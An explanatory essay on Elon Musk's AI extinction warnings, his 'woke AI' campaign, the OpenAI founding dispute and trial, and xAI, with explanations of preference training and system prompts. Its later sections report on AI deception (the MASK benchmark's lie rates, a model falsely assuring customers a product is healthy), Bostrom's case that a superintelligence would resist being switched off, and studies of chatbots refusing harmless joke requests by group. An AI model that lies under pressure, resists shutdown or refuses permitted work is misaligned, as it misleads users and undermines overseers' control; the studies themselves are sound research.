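# Elon Musk's warnings of AI catastrophe and his campaign against "woke AI"

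## Two meanings of AI safety and how they came to be treated as one

Elon Musk has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. Since late 2022 he has also attacked other companies' chatbots as "woke", and he markets his own, Grok, as "truth-seeking". Both complaints concern "AI safety", a term people use for preventing a catastrophe and also for the different work of limiting what a chatbot tells its users. Many American conservatives regard talk of catastrophe as a pretext for limiting speech.

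Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against its makers' intent. Researchers call this existential risk when humanity's survival is at stake. Content safeguards are the training, filters and instructions that stop a chatbot from producing offensive, harmful or illegal material. "Woke AI" is what critics call chatbots they believe developers have trained to favour progressive views on race, sex and politics. Musk's alternative, truth-seeking AI, would say what it finds true even when the answer offends. The conflation means treating work on catastrophic risk and content safeguards as one project, which people who do this usually call censorship.

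"Woke AI" has something close to an official definition in the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14319* (2025), which sets conditions on the language models that federal agencies may buy. The order objects to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it says includes distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in a model's output, and using concepts such as critical race theory and unconscious bias. It also borrows the language of catastrophe, calling DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI".

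### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot starts out as a program that predicts the next word. Its developer trains it on a large part of the internet, slightly adjusting billions of internal numbers after wrong guesses until the guesses improve. The resulting model will continue almost any text in the same style, whether it is a chemistry lecture or a racist rant. Retraining the model on better material would take months and a lot of money, so companies added what *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (Axios, 2024) calls "patchy fixes".

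The most important fix is human-feedback training, the stage at which the developer adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer or that follow written rules. The model writes two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the reward model, which gives every answer a score, r. The usual formula puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Raters split evenly when the scores are equal and pick A about 88% of the time when it scores two points higher. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, developed a variant called Constitutional AI, in which a model does much of the raters' work by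 comparing answers against a written list of principles.

After training, the operator gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. The model processes the instructions and the message as one text, and the operator can rewrite the instructions in minutes without retraining the model. Many operators also run filters, which are separate programs that scan requests and replies and block some of them.

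Three requests to a model might all begin "Write me something short" and differ only in how they end. If the request ends "on making a nerve agent at home", raters will almost always prefer a refusal, and the trained model refuses. If it ends "making fun of" some group, the raters' choice probably depends on the group, so the model may learn to refuse for one group and comply for another. If it ends "in praise of" a politician, the raters may have been told to reward neutrality but apply the rule more strictly to politicians they dislike. All three preferences enter the training as the same kind of number, so the procedure does not treat danger separately from bad manners.

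Training on raters' preferences can also enlarge a small lean. If raters prefer the answer that suits one party by 55 to 45, the formula gives that answer a score 0.2 higher. In the standard mathematics of this training, the ideal result multiplies the original odds of the preferred answer by e^(gap/β), where gap is the difference in scores and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1 the multiplier is about 7.4, so a model that began at 50:50 ends near 88:12. These numbers are made up for illustration, and real training seldom reaches the ideal result. Still, a company's model could acquire a political slant this way, meaning that its answers measurably lean towards one side of political disputes, without anybody having asked for one.

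Users found what looked like such a slant early on. Daniel (2023), in *‘Woke’ vs. ‘based’*, reported that in February 2023 OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, declined to write a poem praising Donald Trump but wrote one praising Joe Biden. This is an anecdote, though, and weak evidence of how a model treats politics in general.

The evidence on jokes is better. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses 80 templates for joke requests to measure how a model's refusal rate changes when the speaker and the target are swapped. A gap of zero means that the model refuses equally often whether a White person mocks a Black person or the reverse. For each category, the paper lists the pair with the largest gaps, so the figures below, in percentage points, come from the extreme end of its results.

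| Pair (the model refuses less when the first mocks the second) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, wealthy | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Gay, straight | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Female, male | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Black, White | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |

The critics have a point, because these models, all from 2024 and 2025, were systematically stricter about jokes at the expense of groups with less social power. Kim and colleagues included Grok to see whether a less restricted model would show the same pattern, and it mostly did not. This suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from choices made in safety training, and less of it from the internet text the models learned from. Race was the exception, with a larger gap in Grok than in Claude. The size of such gaps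 also depends heavily on the prompts. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a broader audit of refusals, confirms that models can refuse a harmless request merely because it names a group. But after correction for how often each group appears in toxic prompts, the gaps were at most 1.16% in Llama-3-8B and 2.16% in Teuken.

### How one term came to cover both

The more common account is that people who feared extinction used the term first. One of the founding research directors of Britain's AI Safety Institute writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make its concern with extinction respectable, by widening it to include problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. Researchers who studied unfair algorithms in lending or policing worked almost entirely apart from those who feared extinction.

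ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought the two meanings together, because human-feedback training, which alignment researchers had developed to control advanced AI, turned out to be useful for making a chatbot polite. (Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend.) Within weeks, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique, worried that people frustrated with "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems" would come to associate the whole problem of alignment with inoffensiveness. Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, quoted Christiano's comments in a reply.

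By March 2024, the term "AI safety" had come to cover a wide range of concerns. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reported that the new US AI Safety Institute had a mandate running from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team, but that merger joined ethics to content moderation, so it is weaker evidence that ethics and catastrophic risk were being combined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of extinction for longer than almost anyone, wanted separate names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' algorithms lend fairly. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive and critic of content moderation, also wanted the two kept apart and blamed the confusion on people "obsessed with the DEI stuff".

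Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that AI safety had always had a broad meaning and that Britain was trying to narrow it. She said academics and trust-and-safety teams had done the foundational work. She may well be right about who first dealt with harmful software in practice, but most accounts of the phrase's history contradict her. Either way, researchers who wanted to be taken seriously widened the term, and progressives then defended the broad meaning on principle, so the conflation did not come only from the right.

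### The case for the conflation

*The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, a newsletter article from Dossier, puts the case bluntly, asking of Anthropic's promise of a harmless model, "Harmless to whom?" The article relies on a few test prompts and concedes that some people in the field do want protection against runaway AI. There is a stronger argument that does not require anyone to be lying about extinction.

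The argument starts from the training described above. The same companies, and often the same teams, use one technique to stop a model from helping make nerve agents and from telling some jokes. The technique requires a definition of harm, and whoever writes that definition decides what the model will say. The public does not see the raters' choices or most of the small adjustments that follow. A company or government that gains the power to enforce "safety" to prevent mass death therefore also gains the means to enforce opinions, and can do so without announcing it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, gave the reason this would matter more than moderation on a social network. In a 2023 manifesto covered by Fortune (2023), he predicted that AI would become "the control layer for everything in the world".

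Dossier adds that if some activists demand a halt to all AI research, a company that only wants to decide what its chatbot may say looks moderate by comparison. On this view, sincere believers in catastrophe help the censors whether they mean to or not.

### The reply

Success at one aim does not bring success at the other. A chatbot could decline every offensive joke and still help a skilled chemist with the hard step in making a weapon, or act against its operator once it has control of a computer. A foul-mouthed chatbot with little knowledge and no access to anything would not threaten civilisation. Politeness and safety are logically independent if a polite chatbot can be safe or dangerous and a rude one can too.

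The tests also differ. Kim and colleagues could measure unequal treatment by swapping two words and counting refusals, but to learn whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a network, evaluators have to give it hard technical tasks and see how far it gets. The US government has itself distinguished between these concerns. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, on renaming the US AI Safety Institute, Lutnick charged that "censorship and regulations" had been disguised as national security, yet the statement commits the renamed body to evaluating AI for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Britain made a similar distinction in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* turned its AI Safety Institute into an AI Security Institute concerned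 with national security and crime. Fortune (2025) reported that officials stressed it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Policies can also treat the two subjects separately. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, dealt mainly with AI incidents causing mass casualties or great financial damage, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. Executive Order 14319 deals with truthfulness and ideological neutrality in federal purchasing and contains no rule on catastrophes. Someone could consistently support either measure and oppose the other.

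Part of the argument still holds, because the two kinds of safety share some tools even if their aims differ. Refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent is both a content safeguard and a defence against mass death, and a company that can train a model to refuse such requests can also train it to withhold an opinion. Casper agreed with Christiano about the backlash but rejected the idea that work on existential safety does not overlap with work on present-day systems.

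The overlap between the two meanings of AI safety supports suspicion of unchecked power over training, but it does not show that catastrophic risk is a pretext. Disclosure partly addresses that suspicion. The Trump administration lets vendors satisfy its neutrality rule by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A published system prompt would expose an instruction to favour one party, but outsiders would need to test the model's answers to detect a lean that came from the raters. Rules about mass-casualty weapons are also much easier to write without taking political sides than rules about offensive speech. Even Andreessen, who dismissed the fears that AI will "kill us" or "ruin our society", accepted that it will make it "easier for bad people to do bad things", in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Marc Andreessen on AI safety and AI for the world* (2023).

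### Why Musk is a test

The reply seems to show that the two ideas are logically separate, at least in their aims. A prominent figure on the right would show that a person can keep them apart if he took catastrophic risk seriously while disliking many content safeguards, and held both positions even when doing so hurt him. But one man's example can't show whether many conservatives do the same. That requires evidence from polls, votes and the media they follow, including Fox News, whose treatment of AI risk is the subject of *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026).

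Musk is the closest there is to a test of the middle claim, about the single prominent figure. He helped found OpenAI in 2015, left in 2018, and bought Twitter (now X) in 2022. In 2024 he gave heavily to Trump's campaign and also backed SB 1047. His AI company, xAI, was founded in 2023, was later renamed SpaceXAI, and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. It makes Grok, so he has to make the same decisions about refusals, disclosure and dangerous capabilities as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Readers can therefore compare his words with his company's conduct, by the standard that applies to the other three.

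Axios credited Musk with leading an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of guardrails on speech. TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI*, published in early 2023, accused him of confusing chatbots' trouble with facts with the largely separate work of making them less racist and sexist. Igor Babuschkin, a researcher whom Musk had approached about the new company, said the goal was to improve reasoning and factual accuracy, not to build a chatbot with fewer safeguards. In December 2022, Musk had tweeted that training AI to be woke, which he equated with training it to lie, was "deadly". If he meant that literally, he was treating the two kinds of safety as one, because he was claiming that the wrong content safeguards could themselves cause a catastrophe.

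## 2014 to 2023: from extinction warnings to the founding of xAI

Musk had been warning about AI for eight years by the time of that tweet, and his best-known warnings until then were not about political bias. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he feared a future like the one in the *Terminator* films, and in August he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Entis 2014, *Elon Musk*). In the same tweet he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might have almost any goal, even a trivial one, and that gathering resources and keeping people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any goal. Such a machine could cause a catastrophe without hating anybody if its makers described its goal slightly wrong and then found that they could no longer correct it.

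Musk gave his most famous warning about AI in October 2014, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) described the remark as unusually forceful. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, quotes him at greater length. Musk compared AI developers to the man in old stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he is summoning. He also said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, at the national and perhaps the international level. He was worried about losing control of a machine, not about what it might say to people.

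Three months after this warning, Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies (Galef, 2015). CSER (2015), which counted Musk among its advisers, said most of the money would pay for technical research and the rest for work in fields such as economics, law and ethics. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported 37 projects. One received $136,000 to study how to keep AI weapons under human control, and a further $1.5 million went towards a research centre to be run by Oxford and Cambridge. The gift was small for a billionaire, but hardly anyone was funding such research in 2015.

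### The quarrel with Google and the founding of OpenAI

Musk was particularly worried about Google. He had been an early investor in DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and said that year that he had put money into AI companies mainly to keep an eye on the field. He was also a friend of Google's co-founder Larry Page, and in court in 2026 he said the friendship ended after he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account, Page answered that this would be fine as long as the AI survived, and when Musk objected, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes the exchange at length. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, dates the exchange to 2015 and reports Musk's claim that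 OpenAI exists because of that insult.

Musk was recalling a private conversation, and he described it to a jury while suing a competitor. But Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, had already described an argument between Musk and Page in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, including Page's use of the word. So Musk did not make up the quarrel for the lawsuit, although he may well have exaggerated its role in creating OpenAI.

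Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, supplied much of the plan. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. By November he was proposing a non-profit whose bylaws would require board consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI that December, and Musk gave it about $38 million over its first years. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google.

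The reasoning behind OpenAI has a problem that recurs in Musk's later AI efforts. If the danger comes from companies rushing to build a machine they can't control, a well-meaning laboratory that joins the rush may make the danger worse. The founders answered that the race would happen anyway and that the winner's motives would matter. That answer is reasonable only if the new laboratory is more careful than the existing ones and stays so when it needs money.

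Musk also called for regulation. In July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI threatened the existence of civilisation and that this was a rare case where government should act before the harm occurred. He wanted a regulator that would first learn what developers were doing and then write rules. He said companies could not slow down on their own because their shareholders would ask why a competitor was moving faster. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anybody knew what they were dealing with. This was an ordinary conservative objection to AI safety, based on the cost of regulation and how little was known. Censorship did not come up, as chatbots were not yet popular in 2017.

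### Who would control OpenAI

The week Musk spoke to the governors, he and Brockman were discussing whether OpenAI should stay a non-profit. OpenAI's researchers had concluded that they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. The 2026 trial centered on what happened next. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying a charity, and Microsoft of helping them.

Before the trial, OpenAI (2024) published a post reproducing emails and text messages from 2015 to 2018. As a party to the case, the company chose which messages to print and blacked out parts of some, but the passages most damaging to Musk are in his own words. In November 2015 he told Altman that a standard corporation with a parallel non-profit would probably be better than Altman's plan. In September 2017 he wrote to Sutskever that under the terms he was proposing, he "would unequivocally have initial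 control of the company". Two days later his wealth manager registered a for-profit company for him named "Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc."

OpenAI summarises this as a demand for "absolute control", which is stronger than what the email proposed. Musk added in the same sentence that his control would change quickly. He would initially appoint four of the seven directors, and the other three founders would hold the remaining seats. The board would then grow to 12 members, or more likely 16. With 16 members, his share would fall to 25%, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with. He wrote that if everybody else on such a board was truly against him and the founders, "we should probably lose".

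Under Musk's terms, however, the board could add or remove a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Four directors who voted as Musk wished could have blocked every appointment that would have diluted his control, so his promise to give up power depended on his still wanting to do so later.

On 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can.) They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", that he feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, and that it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. In the same letter, they admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years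 influence their decisions, and they told Altman that they had not been able to trust his judgement fully.

Nine minutes later Musk replied that he'd had enough. He said the others could either leave and do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and that he would not fund it further until they committed to stay. He sent this five days after registering the for-profit company, and only after the others had questioned his terms, so it supports his later claim that he was defending a charity less well than it seems to when read alone. Most likely, he would accept either a company he controlled or a non-profit nobody could profit from, but would not pay for a company that somebody else controlled.

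In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and suggested greatly expanding OpenAI, the AI work at his car company Tesla, or both. According to OpenAI, he had already proposed merging it into Tesla. Brockman's reply included a warning similar to Musk's own: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Musk left OpenAI's board the next month.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who was at the farewell meeting, told the jury that Musk said he was leaving because Tesla would soon compete with OpenAI for engineers and because he wanted to move faster towards AGI than OpenAI was moving, according to Piedmont Exedra. Achiam said that members of the safety staff asked Musk whether he might be starting a race. When Achiam told him that such a race would be unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam's colleagues later gave him a small trophy with a golden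 donkey and the inscription "Never stop being a jackass for safety". Achiam had reason to support his employer, since he admitted under cross-examination that he had held shares worth more than $10 million. But dozens of people attended the meeting, so inventing this account would have been risky.

### What the trial says about his motives

At the trial, Musk presented himself as the man who had tried to warn everybody. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports his argument that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who wanted to make money from it. He then had to acknowledge that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, did not dispute that AGI might be dangerous, but he suggested through hours of questions that Musk's concern about safety grew whenever somebody else was in charge. When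 Savitt asked about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk asked why it would be a card. The term refers to a developer's description of a model's abilities, limits and safety tests.

Altman testified that the founders believed no single person should control AGI (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). He also said that Musk had at first suggested taking 90% of the equity, as DW reported, and that Musk wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). These last two claims rest mostly on the word of Altman and his company, and Musk's lawyers spent much of the cross-examination on evidence that former colleagues considered Altman dishonest. The claim about Musk's children needs more support, but Musk's own email establishes that he sought control.

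Greed explains less of what Musk did. By OpenAI's own account, he turned down several offers of equity in the for-profit arm after it was set up in 2019, which someone who wanted OpenAI mainly as an investment would have accepted. OpenAI says his only comment on the draft announcement was to ask that it say he had no financial interest. It also says he told the founders in 2017 that he did not care about equity personally and needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

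In court, Savitt asked Musk why he had never created a non-profit to pursue AGI if the structure mattered so much. "I did," Musk said. "I created OpenAI." His lawyers also wanted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has warned of human extinction for years, to testify about that risk to the jury. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to allow that testimony because the case concerned a charitable trust. When Musk's lawyer insisted that the risk was real, she told him it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology", according to Piedmont Exedra.

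In May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide the merits of his case (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), so the verdict doesn't show whether he was sincere.

Someone who believes that AGI could end humanity, and who trusts his own judgement above anyone else's, has a strong reason to want to control it himself. The timing is evidence against the idea that Musk adopted his fear for commercial reasons, because he was issuing warnings, giving money and asking for regulation years before he had an AI laboratory to promote. His critics have a stronger case when they say that his fear, even if sincere, has never stopped him from building AI.

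Musk kept warning about AI after he left OpenAI. In March 2018 he told an audience in Texas that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons and that it was insane to have no regulatory oversight. By that September he sounded defeated, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that he had tried for years to get people to slow down and that nobody had listened. He increasingly talked about adapting to advanced AI as well as preventing it. His brain-implant company, Neuralink, was meant to make people and AI work more closely together, and he told the 2026 jury that its goal was "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis".

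In August 2022 Musk recommended *What We Owe the Future*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, as a close match for his own philosophy. The book argues for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. If humanity survives, most people who will ever live have not been born yet, so the loss from extinction would go far beyond the deaths of everyone alive. MacAskill was also concerned about a catastrophe in which people survive but advanced AI fixes one set of values in place for an extremely long time. That possibility could worry a reader who thought the wrong people were choosing AI's values. The one-line recommendation is weak evidence of what Musk believed, but it shows he was then on friendly terms with the movement that many on the right would later blame for AI regulation.

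### The "woke mind virus"

By then he had also been campaigning for eight months against the "woke mind virus", his name for progressive ideas about identity that he believed were spreading through institutions and shutting down dissent. He began tweeting about it in December 2021, and that month he told *The Babylon Bee*, a conservative satirical website, that it was arguably one of the biggest threats to modern civilisation. He had long described AI in similarly grave terms, but he did not yet connect the two.

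Twitter was the first place where Musk could act on the complaint. In March 2022 it locked *The Babylon Bee*'s account over a joke about a transgender official, and the following month Musk offered to buy the company. He argued that a trusted and inclusive public platform mattered to the future of civilisation. Some longtermists were also interested in the purchase. In March MacAskill had written to Musk suggesting that Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who donated to longtermist causes and was later convicted of fraud, might join him in buying Twitter.

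Musk completed the $44 billion purchase in October 2022 and dismissed about half of the staff within days. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that by May 2023 it had cut its trust and safety staff, who handled abuse and illegal material, by about 30%, and the engineers among them by about 80%. Musk also dismissed most of a small team that studied the ethics of Twitter's algorithms. In 2021, Twitter researchers, including members of that team, had published a study of seven countries, which found that in six of them the platform's algorithm amplified politicians on the right more than those on the left.

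The cuts affected content safeguards on a social network and had no bearing on whether AI might escape human control, but they show that Musk disliked such safeguards enough to remove them at considerable financial cost, since many advertisers left.

ChatGPT came out a month after he took over Twitter. He first reacted on 3 December 2022 with a warning like his earlier ones, calling it "scary good" and saying that dangerously strong AI was not far away. The next day he said he had cut off OpenAI's access to Twitter's data, and complained that OpenAI was no longer open or a non-profit. Less than two weeks after that, he attacked ChatGPT's politics as well, in his tweet about the deadly danger of training AI to be woke.

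In February 2023 a conservative journalist posted an exchange in which ChatGPT maintained that it would be wrong to utter a racial slur even if this was the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. Musk replied that it was concerning. The example was contrived, but it appealed to him because it linked a content safeguard to a catastrophe. Later that month he wrote that the world needed "TruthGPT".

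### 2023: a company, a pause and a summit

The events of the next nine months overlap in a way that affects how one judges them.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Musk's new company, X.AI Corp., incorporates in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute dates its open letter calling for a pause |
| 17 and 18 April | Fox News broadcasts Tucker Carlson's interview with Musk about "TruthGPT" |
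| 12 July | Musk announces xAI, with Dan Hendrycks as an adviser |
| 1 and 2 November | Governments and companies meet at Bletchley Park in England |

The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. It warned of propaganda, machines taking over jobs and the loss of control of civilisation. Musk was its most famous signatory, and his foundation had been a major funder of the institute. He had incorporated his own company 13 days before the date on the letter. This did not become widely known until the middle of April, although reporters had found out in February that he was recruiting researchers.

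Critics charged that he wanted his rivals to stop while he caught up. The letter's terms would have suited him, because a laboratory with no model could hire people, buy chips and train for months without coming near the GPT-4 limit, while OpenAI would have had to stop at once. *Business Insider* reported in April that Musk had bought roughly 10,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, for a project at Twitter. xAI's first model, released after the six months would have ended, was still weaker than GPT-4.

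But any pause set at the level of the best existing model would have helped whoever was behind, so this advantage is weak evidence of what Musk intended. The institute wrote the letter, and its signers included people with no company to protect, such as Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind modern AI. Musk had also been asking for something similar since at least 2017. The hardest part of the charge to answer is that he did not tell the public, when he signed, that he had just founded a competitor, which would have let readers judge his support for themselves. *Elon Musk's only expert witness at the OpenAI trial* still mentioned the contradiction in 2026.

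Carlson was then the most popular host on Fox News, and the April interview brought both of Musk's complaints to a large conservative audience. Musk said that AI could destroy civilisation. He retold the story of Page and the insult, and again called for a government agency that would begin by finding out what developers were doing. He also accused OpenAI of training its chatbot to lie. He proposed building a "maximum truth-seeking AI", on the theory that a machine trying to understand the universe would find humans too interesting to destroy. He admitted he was starting late, and described his venture as a third option beside Google and OpenAI.

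Viewers could take two different messages from the interview. One was that AI was dangerous enough to need a federal regulator, an unusual message for Carlson's programme. The other was that liberals in San Francisco were teaching machines to deceive people and that Musk would build a better AI. The second was easier to remember and fitted what the audience already believed about technology companies. Musk gave the two equal weight and offered a single remedy for both, which made them harder to separate.

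In July, four months after the letter, Musk introduced xAI as a company that would try to understand the true nature of the universe. Its 12 founding members came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. In a public conversation on Twitter, Musk said that he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it and hope to do so in a good way. He had returned to the reasoning behind OpenAI's founding in 2015, with OpenAI now replacing Google as the rival to counter.

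Musk's choice of Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI was the clearest sign that he still cared about catastrophic risk. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In May it had published a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks took a symbolic salary of one dollar from xAI and no shares, so he had almost no financial reason to give Musk his approval.

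Yet Hendrycks had earlier warned that a new developer would add to competitive pressure, which was central to his account of how AI could go wrong. A company that spends an extra month testing a model risks losing customers to one that does not, so even companies that care about safety come under pressure to test less. Another well-funded entrant leaves the others less time for testing. Achiam had made much the same objection to Musk in person five years before. Hendrycks could reasonably have thought that xAI would exist with or without him and would be safer with him, but as an adviser he could only make recommendations. Musk kept the power to decide, as he had wanted to at OpenAI.

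Musk kept asking for outside supervision after he founded xAI. In September 2023, after a closed meeting with US senators and the heads of other technology companies, he told reporters that the industry needed a referee. In November, at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, he called AI one of the biggest threats to humanity and proposed an independent referee who could observe what the leading companies were doing and sound the alarm. He had made nearly the same request to the governors six years earlier, but a referee would now have to inspect his own company too.

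## Does training an AI to be politically correct make it dangerous?

The day before he appeared at Bletchley Park, Musk told Joe Rogan that an AI could adopt human extinction as a goal if its developers "implicitly programmed" it with the political values he blamed for ruining downtown San Francisco. The Chinook Observer's *Elon Musk reveals his greatest fear about artificial intelligence* reports that he had in mind Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement.

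Musk thinks the danger of an AI catastrophe is real and that some content safeguards could cause one. This links his two complaints differently from the usual conflation, which treats catastrophe as a pretext for censorship. If he is right, removing political slant from a chatbot reduces catastrophic risk, and a company that adds slant in the name of safety makes its product more dangerous.

### The argument in six steps

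Musk has made the argument in pieces, in tweets and interviews from 2022 onwards. Half of it is about lying.

1. Some of what political correctness requires people to say is false. In May 2024, while criticising OpenAI and Google, Musk said that political correctness is "often simply not true", as Euronews (2024) reported.
2. A company that trains a model to be politically correct is therefore "programming AI to lie".
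3. A model that learns to lie becomes dangerous. Musk had called such training deadly in December 2022, and he told Tucker Carlson the following April that there was "a path to AI dystopia", which was to train AI to be deceptive, according to Zahn (2023), in *Elon Musk slams AI 'bias' and calls for 'TruthGPT'*.

One of Musk's examples is HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Aigazine, which relays a post on X and gives no transcript, reports that he used HAL to warn against forcing an AI to produce falsehoods. In the sequel, HAL's designer explains that the computer had orders to give the crew accurate information but also to hide the purpose of their mission from them, which it no longer had to do once they were dead.

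The other half is about priorities, and it ends with a remedy.

4. Political training distorts what a model treats as important. Musk told Rogan in 2025 that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini had both rated misgendering Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former Olympic champion, as worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. SPORTbible quotes the passage.
5. A powerful enough model will act on those priorities. "If you eliminate all humans then no-one can get mis-gendered," he said.
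6. An AI that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking" would be safer. He gave the reason when he introduced xAI in July 2023, in a remark quoted by Fortune (2023): "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity."

After Gemini drew racially diverse versions of historical figures in early 2024, Musk also argued that an AI told to pursue diversity at any cost might kill people to achieve it. In September 2024, he reposted his remarks from that May with the words "Major concern" (Perkins, 2024, *Musk Reiterates Concerns ‘Extremely Dangerous’ Approach to AI*). AM 920 The Answer, a conservative radio station, later shared the misgendering example with its listeners in *Musk issues woke AI warning*.

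### Refusals, mistakes and lies

Step 2 depends on what counts as a lie. Lying usually means saying something you believe is false so that someone else will believe it. A chatbot that declines to tell a joke hasn't lied, because it hasn't asserted anything. A chatbot that repeats a common misconception from its training text has made a mistake, not lied. But a chatbot can lie while refusing a request, if it says that it never praises politicians and then praises one.

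Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test on this definition. The last name on the paper is Dan Hendrycks, the safety researcher who advised xAI. They wrote 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They first give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic situation in which a false answer would serve some purpose. Then they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and the model lies when its statement under pressure contradicts that belief. They record evasions, refusals and inconsistent beliefs separately, not as lies.

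*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example in which a model assures customers that a product is healthy after showing that it knows about an investigation into harmful substances.

Of the models the paper lists scores for, xAI's Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples. The rate was 48.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 44.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of these models are now old, and one bad score for Grok doesn't show that lighter safeguards cause lying. The scoring is also imperfect, matching human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150. But the results do not suggest that models from the more politically cautious companies lied more.

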